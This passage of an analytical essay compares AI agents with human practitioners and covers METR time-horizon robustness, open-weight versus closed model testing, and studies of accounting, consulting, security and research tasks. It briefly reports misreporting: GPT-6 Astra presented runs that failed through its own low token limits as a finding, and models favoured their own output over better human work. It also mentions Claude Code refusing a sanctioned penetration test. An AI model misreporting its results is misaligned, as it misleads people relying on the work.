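Today's best agents are far beyond the flat stretch, so the finding mostly changes the account of progress in the GPT-4 years. But difficulty may not keep rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours. If there were another flat stretch there, a small improvement in an agent could raise its time horizon from 40 hours to 200.

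Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their method also gives each model an ability score that needs no conversion into hours. After rescaling, these scores almost match the straight-line horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to track the models' ability on its tasks well, even where the values in minutes are doubtful.

### Why the trend is firmer than the level

A single agent's horizon can change substantially under reasonable changes to the analysis. In one check, METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the record, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. A few failures on easy tasks had kept the original fitted curve shallow, so it didn't fall to 50% until the tasks were long. Without those failures, the curve fell more steeply and crossed 50% at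 a shorter task length.

After METR's November update, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. METR treats each task's time as exactly known, but ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty from failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times through to the final results. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The table lists the reanalysis alongside METR's own checks.

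| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out publicly available tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7.2 | METR |
| Use another reasonable curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% | METR |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% | METR |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Rise of 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
| Shift all human times by the typical spread between people | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 | ErnestScribbler |

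Some of these corrections have opposite effects. METR's rough 30% reduction for noisy times and the 28–47% increase for failed attempts would nearly cancel if one could simply combine them, but they come from separate analyses.

The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. This is because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor does not change the doubling time. Suppose the best agent's horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings at four months each. If every human time in the suite is twice too long, the true horizons are half an hour and 8 hours, which is still four doublings in 16 months.

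An error that grows with task length changes the measured doubling time. If the short tasks are timed correctly and only the long ones are timed at twice their true length, the true horizons are 1 hour and 8 hours, which is three doublings in 16 months, or one every 5.3 months. ErnestScribbler suggests one such bias, that METR may have had stronger contractors on the harder tasks, but the public data can't test it. The human times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the easier ones, so recent agents' horizons would be too low and the true doubling time shorter than the published one. The heavy use of estimates for long tasks could bias the doubling time in the other direction.

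The trend also depends on which tasks are in the suite, as the drop from 165 to 131 days showed. The reanalysis supports METR's doubling time even if there were errors in measuring how long humans took, but a different set of software tasks could still give a different rate, and accounting tasks might give yet another.

At 3.6 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error in the agent's time horizon amounts to about four months of progress, which a forecaster looking several years ahead can tolerate. But a firm that wants to hand over a ten-hour job this month needs to know whether the horizon is 12, 27 or 62 hours, and it would do better to time its own staff on its own tasks.

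## Comparing open-weight and closed models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. A closed model is available only through its developer's products or interfaces. The GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai and the Kimi models from its competitor Moonshot AI are open-weight, while Claude and OpenAI's flagship GPT models are closed. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because the standard definition of open source also requires information about training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases and finds that none met this requirement.

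A finding that an agent matches accountants is useful to a firm only if the firm can use that agent. Some firms may not send their clients' ledgers to outside companies, and an open-weight model lets them keep the files on their own machines. If they rent the same model from a hosting company, the ledgers still go to an outside company, as they would with a closed model. But the strongest open-weight models need a lot of hardware. On an index of general ability, Mozilla puts the best model that fits on one server ten points below the leader, and the best for a single graphics processor 23 points below. A firm that hosts its own agent may therefore get a weaker one than the agent that matched accountants.

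Many firms choose open-weight models because they are cheap. Mozilla's technology chief says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks, but the difference is often much smaller. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). A run that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $3 instead of $6, and three extra minutes of checking by an accountant paid $60 an hour would cancel the saving.

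Token prices also don't fully determine the cost of a task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared the cost of running the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability, on tasks that both solved. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

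### The same weights on different hosts

The choice of hosting company can change an open-weight model's score by more than most differences between models. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6 through 15 hosts on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored around 80% on Together and Fireworks but below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud.

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis also found large differences between hosts running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It ran the model on a mathematics contest 32 times on each host, and the scores ranged from about 93% to about 37% (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*), so chance is an unlikely explanation. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* (ndurner) reports that the model scored 6.3 percentage points lower on GPQA Diamond on Amazon's Bedrock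 service than on the leading host, and that testers later reported higher scores. A Bedrock user would have seen the model improve even though its weights had not changed.

Hosts can save memory through quantization, which means storing a model's parameters less precisely. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and one terabyte at 8 bits. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights and ran the 8-bit version on their own cloud servers, because Z.ai seems to serve that version. They checked their setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics contest.

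That check works well for short questions but could miss a loss that matters in long tasks. Suppose lower precision reduced an agent's success at each step from 99.5% to 99%. The score on single-step questions would fall by half a point, which is too little to notice, but the chance of completing 100 independent steps without an error would fall from 61% to 37%. Agents repair some of their errors, so the actual loss would be smaller, but a tester can't estimate it from a GPQA score.

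Tool calls can also fail because of how a model is hosted. To open a file, for example, an agent's model writes a request in a fixed format, which the host's software must recognise and pass on. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM, a program for serving models. On the service run by its developer, Moonshot, the model had made 1,286 tool calls in response to 4,000 requests, with no formatting errors. On vLLM's default settings, the engineer found that tool calling was broken. An agent with this fault can't open a bank statement, so its failure on a bookkeeping task isn't evidence about its bookkeeping ability.

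Moonshot acknowledged the problem in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, which introduces an update to its free test for hosts. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a host the same prompts that Moonshot used, then compares when the model calls a tool, and the contents of the call, with Moonshot's results. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of checks that Moonshot released with Kimi K2.6 to cover mathematics and images as well. The checks treat Moonshot's own service as correct, so they would not catch a fault that the service shared with other hosts.

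### Unequal limits and settings

A model's context limit is the amount of text it can take into account at once, and a long task can fill it with files and tool results. Models with the same limit may not use it equally well. In a test with several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%, according to Mozilla. A bookkeeping agent that loses track of an invoice it read two hundred steps earlier would look careless, and evaluators could not have predicted the error from a short accounting quiz or the advertised limit.

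Scaffolds complicate comparisons between open-weight and closed models, as they do any other comparison. The Decoder reports that changing the scaffold moved scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking.

Reasoning effort is harder to equalise than it looks, because each developer defines its own settings. One company's "high" may allow more reasoning than another's "max". CAISI gives agents a common budget of weighted tokens instead:

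weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 distinct tokens. Its scaffold resends the record at every step, so the total input comes to 5 million tokens. The run uses 100,000 + 46,000 + 100,000 = 246,000 weighted tokens, about a quarter of the 1 million that CAISI allows on its longer tasks. A weighted token limit is a sensible way to equalise effort, but it doesn't equalise spending, because Kimi K3.1 Pro could use twice as many tokens as Opus 5.5 for the same money.

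### What stays hidden in a closed model

A closed model may come with parts that the tester can't inspect, such as filters, extra instructions or a second model that takes over some requests. Mozilla notes that the published scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are for deployed systems with fallbacks. Comparing such scores is fair for a firm that would buy the whole system, but it compares systems rather than individual models.

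When CAISI measured the capabilities of GLM-5.2 and its competitors, it tested Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview with their external safeguards switched off, a configuration that ordinary customers don't get. The safeguards would probably make little difference on bank reconciliations, but they could decide the result on security work, where the public version may refuse to continue.

A developer can also change a closed system without announcing it. Dated names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 reduce this risk, but they don't guarantee that the filters and other software around the model stay the same. An outsider has to infer a change from scores, which vary between runs even when the system stays the same. Bjarnason and colleagues' figures on repeated runs, described earlier, suggest that detecting a two-point shift would take about nine runs of a 500-task benchmark before the change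 and nine after it, and few testers will have done the earlier runs.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several estimates from 2026 express the gap as a lag, the time since closed models first reached the level open-weight models have now. Epoch AI and CAISI combined many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at security tasks, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis.

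| Published | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Best available from January to May | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| July | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| October | GLM-5.3, security tasks only | 6–7 months | Barry |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months when the weights came out, 3 months by December | Raschka |

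The methods differ too much for the column to show a trend. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Under this lenient rule, a model with fewer results counts as having caught up sooner because its score is more uncertain. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew from four months to six.

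The choice of benchmarks matters even more. On the tests in DeepSeek's report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI is an American agency comparing Chinese models with American ones, so its choice of tests deserves some scrutiny. However, it committed to the tests before seeing the results, and two were not public. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving public scores.

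A lag also grows with time, even if the models stay the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), Doubleword had projected that the gap would close completely that same day, but it drew the trend line from a single benchmark and didn't take it too seriously.

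### Months and percentage points

An open-weight model with an eight-month lag can trail a closed model by very different margins on different benchmarks. In CAISI's comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, a gap of 6 percentage points. On PortBench, where an agent rewrites a command-line program in another language, they scored 44% and 78%, a gap of 34 points.

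CAISI's statistical model helps to explain this. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high on any task. What this means in percentage points depends on how hard the task is:

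| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 10% | 61% | 51 points |

On easy tasks, both models score near the maximum and seem almost equal. A firm whose month-end work is mostly routine might reasonably not care about the difference between them, but a firm with awkward accounts would notice it every month.

The lag in time and the gap in performance can also differ because the lag depends on how fast closed models are improving. If the best closed score on a test rises from 90% to 92% in a year, an open-weight model that has just reached 90% is a year behind but only two points short. Progress on METR's time horizons is fast, so a short lag can mean a large gap in performance. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail by 4.4 months and that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, which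 means closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long. With the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long.

Mozilla's estimate relies on little recent data. To test an open-weight model, METR needs a host that runs the model correctly and does not keep METR's private tasks. METR's log of updates up to May 2026 lists no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025.

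### Does the gap widen on long tasks?

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that it does:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% |

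GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on the science questions but is well behind on all three agentic tests. PortBench is private, so memorised answers could explain part of the contrast, but the gap is also wide on the hacking challenges, which are public. Task length is a plausible cause, because longer tasks give small weaknesses in planning or checking more chances to cause failure. The contrast could also arise because scores on the science questions are near the ceiling, which leaves little room for a gap to show. To separate these two explanations, a tester would need short and long tasks on which the closed model succeeds equally often.

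Results on other agentic tasks are mixed. In Mozilla's summary of mostly vendor-run tests, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench, against 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and came first on SpreadsheetBench 2. It was 92 rating points behind Claude Fable 5 on the professional tasks of GDPval-AA v2, which means losing about 63% of comparisons between the two. The gap was much wider on the audit tasks mentioned earlier, where Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, passed more than twice as many attempts as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

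Only a few of these tests have a human reference. One that does is *OR-License*, for which Wang and colleagues turned paid consulting projects in operations research into 31 tasks. Agents could question a simulated client, and each model attempted every task five times in Claude Code. A plan is usable if it breaks no hard rule, and the quality of usable plans is relative to the solution that the client originally accepted, which counts as 100%. The table shows three closed models and two smaller models from developers that publish their weights:

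| Model and reasoning setting | Usable plans | Quality of usable plans | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 (high) | 88% | 98% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (extra high) | 85% | 101% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5 (extra high) | 77% | 100% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (high) | 70% | 99% | 69% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (max) | 63% | 101% | 63% |

The DeepSeek and GLM models fell behind because they produced fewer usable plans, but the usable plans they did produce were about as good as the expert's. However, each model's quality score covers only the tasks for which it produced a usable plan, and those may have been the easier ones. DeepSeek's model is also slightly closer to Claude Opus 5 than Opus 5 is to Grok, so whether a model is open-weight explains only part of the ranking. Claude Code, which Anthropic built, did not give Claude a visible advantage.

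The test doesn't show how well the best open-weight agents would do, because Flash models are their developers' smaller models and the reasoning settings differ. The experts score 100% by design, as in the freelance projects, because only accepted solutions became references.

### Designing a fair comparison

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an open-weight or a closed agent comes closer to accountants on month-end work. A reasonable design would be:

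1. Fix 100 tasks and the grading rules, and have accountants attempt the same tasks.
2. Pin the versions. For the open-weight model, keep the weights and record the precision, the serving software and its settings. For the closed model, record the dated version name, the settings and the days of the test.
3. Run the open-weight model on the tester's own servers, confirm the developer's published scores and check the tool calls. Then add two commercial hosts that firms actually use.
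4. Run both models in one common scaffold, and also in the scaffold that suits each best. Choose the latter on separate practice tasks.
5. Spend the same number of engineering hours on each model's prompts and settings, and report results at equal token budgets and at equal cost.
6. Repeat a few tasks with the closed model at the end, to catch large changes.

With one attempt per task, this takes 800 runs, 600 of them for the open-weight model, which is tested on three hosts and in two scaffolds. The tester should choose the main comparison before the runs begin. Otherwise the comparison favors the open-weight model, which gets the best of six results while the closed model gets the best of two.

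The engineering hours matter because a small adjustment can change scores by more than the gap between the models being compared. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with an answer format that Z.ai recommends, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. On those tests, GLM-5.2 scored within about three points of every closed model.

In a forum post, louismegatron argues that two attempts with a cheap Chinese model can match one attempt with a leading closed model and still cost less. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of a model on the same METR task usually all pass or all fail, so a second attempt would add much less. Someone also has to identify which attempt succeeded, which adds a significant labour cost in accounting.

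### Repeatable results or the best available agent

Researchers can still check an open-weight model's results after the closed models in the same study have been withdrawn. Another laboratory can load the same parameters and run the same tasks if the first one published its scaffold, settings and grader. The scores won't match exactly, since runs vary even at a temperature of zero, but they should agree within the expected error. Open weights don't reveal a model's training data, so they don't rule out contamination.

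However, showing that agents have reached the level of practitioners takes only one agent that has. If an open-weight agent falls short of accountants, a closed one may still match them. This is quite likely when the shortfall is small, because open-weight models lag closed ones by several months. A study limited to open-weight models could therefore be fully reproducible and still give the wrong answer about AI in general. If the open-weight agent does match accountants, the claim is established and others can test it.

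Testers who want to claim that agents in general match human practitioners should include the best agent they can get and state the date of the test. A firm that must keep its data in-house needs results for an open-weight model on hardware it can afford, so the leading closed model's score is of little use to it.

An open-weight agent is worth including even in a study of closed ones, because later testers can rerun exactly the same agent. Suppose it completes 60% of the tasks this year and accountants complete 70%. In two years, another team reruns it with newly recruited accountants. The agent again completes 60%, but the accountants complete 85%. The agent's unchanged score suggests that the tasks and the grader still work as before, so the team should look for an explanation in whom it recruited, what it paid them, or how long they had.

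## What direct comparisons with practitioners found

Few studies have given agents and practitioners the same multi-step work, and their results conflict. In an October 2026 accounting study, Claude Opus 5 outscored every accountant who took part. In November, a research group tested six recent models on its own employees' work, and none met the group's standard. The table lists three other studies.

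| Field | Human side | Tasks | Human result | Best agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 12 licensed accountants | 4 month-end scenarios | About 37% on average | 100% |
| Operations research | Solutions that clients had accepted | 31 consulting problems | 100% by definition | 87% |
| Computer security | 10 professionals | 1 live network | 25 to 111 points | 95 points |
| Research work | The standard expected of employees | 11 tasks in October | 100% by definition | 65% in October, 82% in November |
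| General computer work | 48 freelancers | 16 tasks | Higher than any agent's | Success rate 32.5% below people's |

In the accounting, security and general studies, people attempted the tasks under test conditions and could fail. The other two studies used accepted work or an employer's expectations as the human standard, so they could not record human failures.

### Month-end accounting

For Mercor's study, Barton gave 12 licensed accountants four month-end accounting scenarios. Each required them to search a company's files for the right figures, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. They worked without AI or help from colleagues. Their scores ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

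The study was originally meant to measure how much AI helps accountants. But the models scored perfectly on their own, which left no improvement to measure, so the study compared unaided people with AI instead.

Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 63 percentage points on these four scenarios, but the results are weak evidence about how the agent and practitioners would compare on a fifth. In the earlier calculation with twelve people and four tasks, 48 such results could carry about as much information as seven independent ones. The agent's 20 successes in 20 attempts are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

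The origin of the tasks matters more than the sample size. They are simplified versions of tasks from Mercor's accounting benchmark, which has 100 tasks and 1,475 criteria. Mercor reports a top score of 71.5% on that benchmark. The original tasks were written to defeat AI models, by repeatedly adding realistic requirements that are easy to overlook and that affect one another. In the simplified versions, newer models meet these requirements while people still miss them, which is the late effect of selection against models described earlier.

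The task authors expected a junior accountant to score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%. Employers would have noticed if accountants did this badly on an ordinary month's books, when they have last month's workbook, a colleague who knows why a supplier gets paid twice, and someone who reviews the result. One of the task authors told Barton that the results were due to the conditions and the scoring.

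The study's title calls the participants junior accountants, although they averaged about five and a half years' experience and all held a licence. Many firms would no longer call them junior. The label matters because the 37% result is slightly better than the study's prediction for juniors but much worse than its prediction for mid-level accountants. An employer could also infer from the label that experienced staff would have beaten the agent, which the study didn't test.

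In Mercor's cost comparison, Opus 5 cost $0.21 for each criterion it met. The accountants, priced at the median American accountant's wage, cost $10.35, or 49 times as much. If they met about 37% of the criteria, they cost about $3.80 for each criterion they attempted, which is 18 times the agent's $0.21. The rest of the difference comes from their low scores. The agent's figure leaves out the cost of having an accountant check its work, which the earlier cost examples suggest would be far larger than the cost of the run.

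Mercor has a commercial interest in these benchmarks. The company hires professionals to train and test AI, and told Fortune (2026) that it had taken on 30,000 contractors the year before. It built the parent benchmark with Ramp, which has its own AI platform for accountants (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*). Barton also argues that benchmarks are moving towards tasks that only AI can do fully, some of which take many experts tens of hours to build. Mercor would be well placed to supply those experts.

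None of this makes the scores wrong. Barton's write-up acknowledges that the results don't show accountants to be replaceable, that the tasks suited the models' strengths, and that Mercor considered not publishing because it feared misinterpretation. Still, it would be useful to have the study repeated by a group that doesn't supply experts or sell accounting software.

The change over time may be the most persuasive result, because the tasks and the human scores stayed the same. GPT-4o scored close to zero, OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%. Some cheaper and open-weight models, such as Qwen3.5-122B, still score below the accountants' average, so a firm can't assume that every current model is good enough.

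The design supports the claim that the best agents are faster and more accurate than licensed accountants on well-specified month-end exercises with hidden traps, in an unfamiliar company's files and with nobody to ask. It can't show how the agents would compare with the people who normally keep that company's books.

### Operations research consulting

The *OR-License* benchmark is based on consulting projects from ten industries, worth $3.68 million in total. People with at least three years' professional experience removed identifying details from the original requirements and data and prepared them for the agents.

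Each agent had up to 12 hours per task and could ask a simulated client up to 200 questions. The client would reveal business facts but give no advice on solving the problem. A hidden program then checked the plan against every hard rule in every test case. If a delivery schedule worked for nine depots but overloaded a lorry at the tenth, the whole task counted as a failure.

Across eleven models, the share of usable plans ranged from 45% for Tencent's Hy3 to 88% for Grok 4.6. The quality of the usable plans varied little between models, from 97% to 101% of the experts'. When unusable plans were scored as zero, even Grok fell 13.5 percentage points short of the experts. Wang and colleagues attribute 11.6 of those points to unusable plans and only 1.8 to plans that were usable but worse than the experts'.

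However, the experts' solutions score 100% by design, so an agent can hardly beat them. With an 88% success rate, Grok's usable plans would have had to be 13% better than the experts' to match their score, and on some problems the expert's plan may already be close to the best possible. Another consultant, given the same files and 12 hours, would probably sometimes break a rule too. The comparison therefore shows how far agents are from finished professional work, but not whether they would beat a professional working under the same conditions.

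Errors in writing or running the program were the largest category for only two of the eleven models. The other nine more often solved the wrong problem. For Claude Opus 5, 42.7% of the recorded errors concerned fixed rules, such as a limit the plan had to respect. For Grok, 69% concerned either what the client wanted to optimise or what it would know at the time of each decision. With an error of the latter kind, a program might run correctly but schedule deliveries using orders that the client would not have received yet.

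The agents could have prevented some of these errors by asking questions. Depending on the model, they asked 87% to 98% of their questions before writing any code to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues found that these early questions led to a confirmed fix for a specific problem 11% to 37% of the time. The rate was about 56% when DeepSeek's model asked once it had a first, incomplete plan, and 71% when another Tencent model asked while its complete plan was still failing its own checks.

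Part of that difference is inevitable, because someone who asks a question late usually has a specific problem to fix. But consultants also learn what to ask by trying to build something, and the agents seldom asked the client more questions once they had started building.

The simulated client may have caused a few failures. When experts tested it with ordinary questions, 95.5% of its replies were accurate and complete and followed the rules on what it could disclose. If errors were independent, an agent that asked 20 such questions would get at least one faulty reply about 60% of the time. Real clients make mistakes too, but a consultant who has met them may know which answers to doubt.

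The published variation between runs implies that Claude Opus 5 got the same verdict in all five runs on 28 of the 31 tasks, and that it failed every run on five or six of those. GPT-5.6 Sol had mixed results on ten tasks and failed every run on at most one. A firm with a reliable program for checking plans could rerun Sol until a plan passed, but rerunning Opus 5 would rarely help. To build that program, somebody would first have to write down every rule, including the ones the agents overlooked.

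On this evidence, the best agents can usually turn a client's own materials into a plan about as good as the one the client paid for, but they still break hard rules too often for anyone to use the plan without checking it.

### Security testing on a live network

In a penetration test, an organisation pays security professionals to look for weaknesses in its systems before criminals find them. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several agents test a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines.

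The researchers recruited the professionals through referrals, security communities and professional organisations, and paid each $2,000 for at least ten hours' work. Most held recognised certificates, and several had discovered serious flaws in widely used software. The agents included ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers had built, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate step checks each finding before submission. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

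Each valid report earned points for difficulty and for the harm the weakness could do:

score = sum over valid reports of (difficulty + severity)

difficulty = D + E if the tester demonstrated the weakness, or D − 0.2E if the tester only confirmed it

D is a rating of how hard the weakness was to find, and E of how hard it was to exploit. Severity is worth 8 points for a critical weakness, then 5, 3, 2 and 1 for lesser ones. The researchers chose to reward complex findings more than an ordinary test would. Selected results were:

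| Rank of 15 | Tester | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. Its place near the top doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, because it would also have come second on severity alone and third on either difficulty or the number of valid reports. Its exact rank is less certain, because it led the next professional by 5.2 points, which is less than a single critical finding is worth.

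This formula does not penalize false reports, although a client has to investigate every one. Two of the better version's 11 reports were invalid, and a penalty of 3 points for each would have put it behind the professional in third place. The GPT-5 version did worse, with four invalid reports and a duplicate. Of the professionals' 71 reports, 69 were valid, one was invalid and one was a duplicate. In one false report, ARTEMIS claimed a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page, a mistake that a person looking at the screen would be unlikely to make.

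The same dependence on text explains other differences. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness that required working through a graphical interface, and ARTEMIS missed it. But when modern browsers refused to load a page on an old server, the professionals gave up, while both versions of ARTEMIS found a weakness there. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once, whereas one of the strongest professionals noted a promising lead and never returned to it.

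When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once. This suggests it had the technical skill but often failed to identify where to look.

Scores depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, an existing security scaffold that stopped within two hours. Claude Code refused the task. In a study limited to existing products, agents would have ranked below nearly all the professionals.

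The researchers also designed the second version of their scaffold after analysing how one of the strongest professionals had worked on the same network, an advantage that a client's agent would lack. This may not have given the agent any answers, but it makes the test less independent. The winning professional had also done a good deal of preliminary work before the official start.

The headline cost comparison mixes two agents. Lin and colleagues contrast $18 an hour for an agent with $60 for a professional, but the $18 agent came seventh. The agent that came second cost $59 an hour. Over ten hours, the second-place agent cost about $66 per valid finding, compared with $30 for the cheaper agent, $87 for the average professional and $46 for the winner. These figures exclude the person who watched the agents throughout and could stop them at any moment. Paying that person $60 an hour would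 roughly double the cost of the better agent.

Ten hours is also short for work that usually takes a week or two. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. With ten people, one network and one run of each agent, Lin and colleagues could not run meaningful statistical tests. But their study establishes that a well-designed agent using models from 2025 could compete with strong professionals in a short search of a real network, although it raised more false alarms. Since the models are now old, today's agents would probably do better.

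### A research group's own work

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The project grew out of an earlier attempt by Anson Ho, one of its researchers, to hand several of his own tasks to AI agents, which failed all of them.

Epoch AI graded the new tasks by the criteria it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score in October, at 65%.

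They warn against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation. The criteria that the models met may be the easier ones, and a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models' abilities. Even if most of the experiment was competent, the report would have misled anyone who relied on it.

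Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart too crowded to read comfortably, while a staff designer given the same task made a simple one. In general, the models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

Hong's November report covers newer models, again graded by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. If the tasks and criteria were the same in both rounds, the score of Anthropic's leading model rose 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's did not improve. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, so the index would have poorly predicted which was more useful in this office.

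Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. This standard is lower than the employee standard, but it matters in practice because an organisation can hire a contractor for a single defined analysis. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it risky to let them decide when work is finished.

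The finding that no task met the standard partly reflects how Epoch AI maintains the set. The group removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and staff now partly automate that step. If that task had stayed as a twelfth and scored near 100%, October's average would have risen only from 65% to about 68%, but one task would have met the standard.

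The study mostly compares agents with a standard that employees themselves don't always meet on a first draft. A new colleague given the same instructions might also score below 100%. The grading depends on judgment, as Epoch AI acknowledges in an earlier essay, though it still calls such tests an underrated way to track AI's effect on actual jobs. The graders know the work better than any outside panel could, but they also have a stake in whether a machine can do it. The study is therefore good evidence of what one demanding employer would accept from an agent without further work, but weak evidence of how agents compare with other people who might apply for the job.

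### How freelancers and agents went about it

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, examined how agents work as well as how often they succeed. The researchers hired three freelancers for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, administration, writing and design. The freelancers had relevant education and current jobs in the field, and could use any software, including AI. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source scaffold OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

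The researchers recorded every click, keystroke and screen, and used a language model to group these actions into steps with a stated purpose. They matched the steps of different workers. Two people doing the same task shared 83.5% of their steps. People and agents shared 74.6%, or 84.4% when the comparison included only agents that reached the end of the task and people who worked without AI.

At this level, a capable agent seems to work much as a person does, but the smaller actions within each step are quite different. Agents' actions matched those of people who wrote programs 34.9% of the time and those of everyone else 7.1% of the time. To make slides, a freelancer would open PowerPoint and move things around until they looked right, while an agent would write code that generated the slides, often without seeing them.

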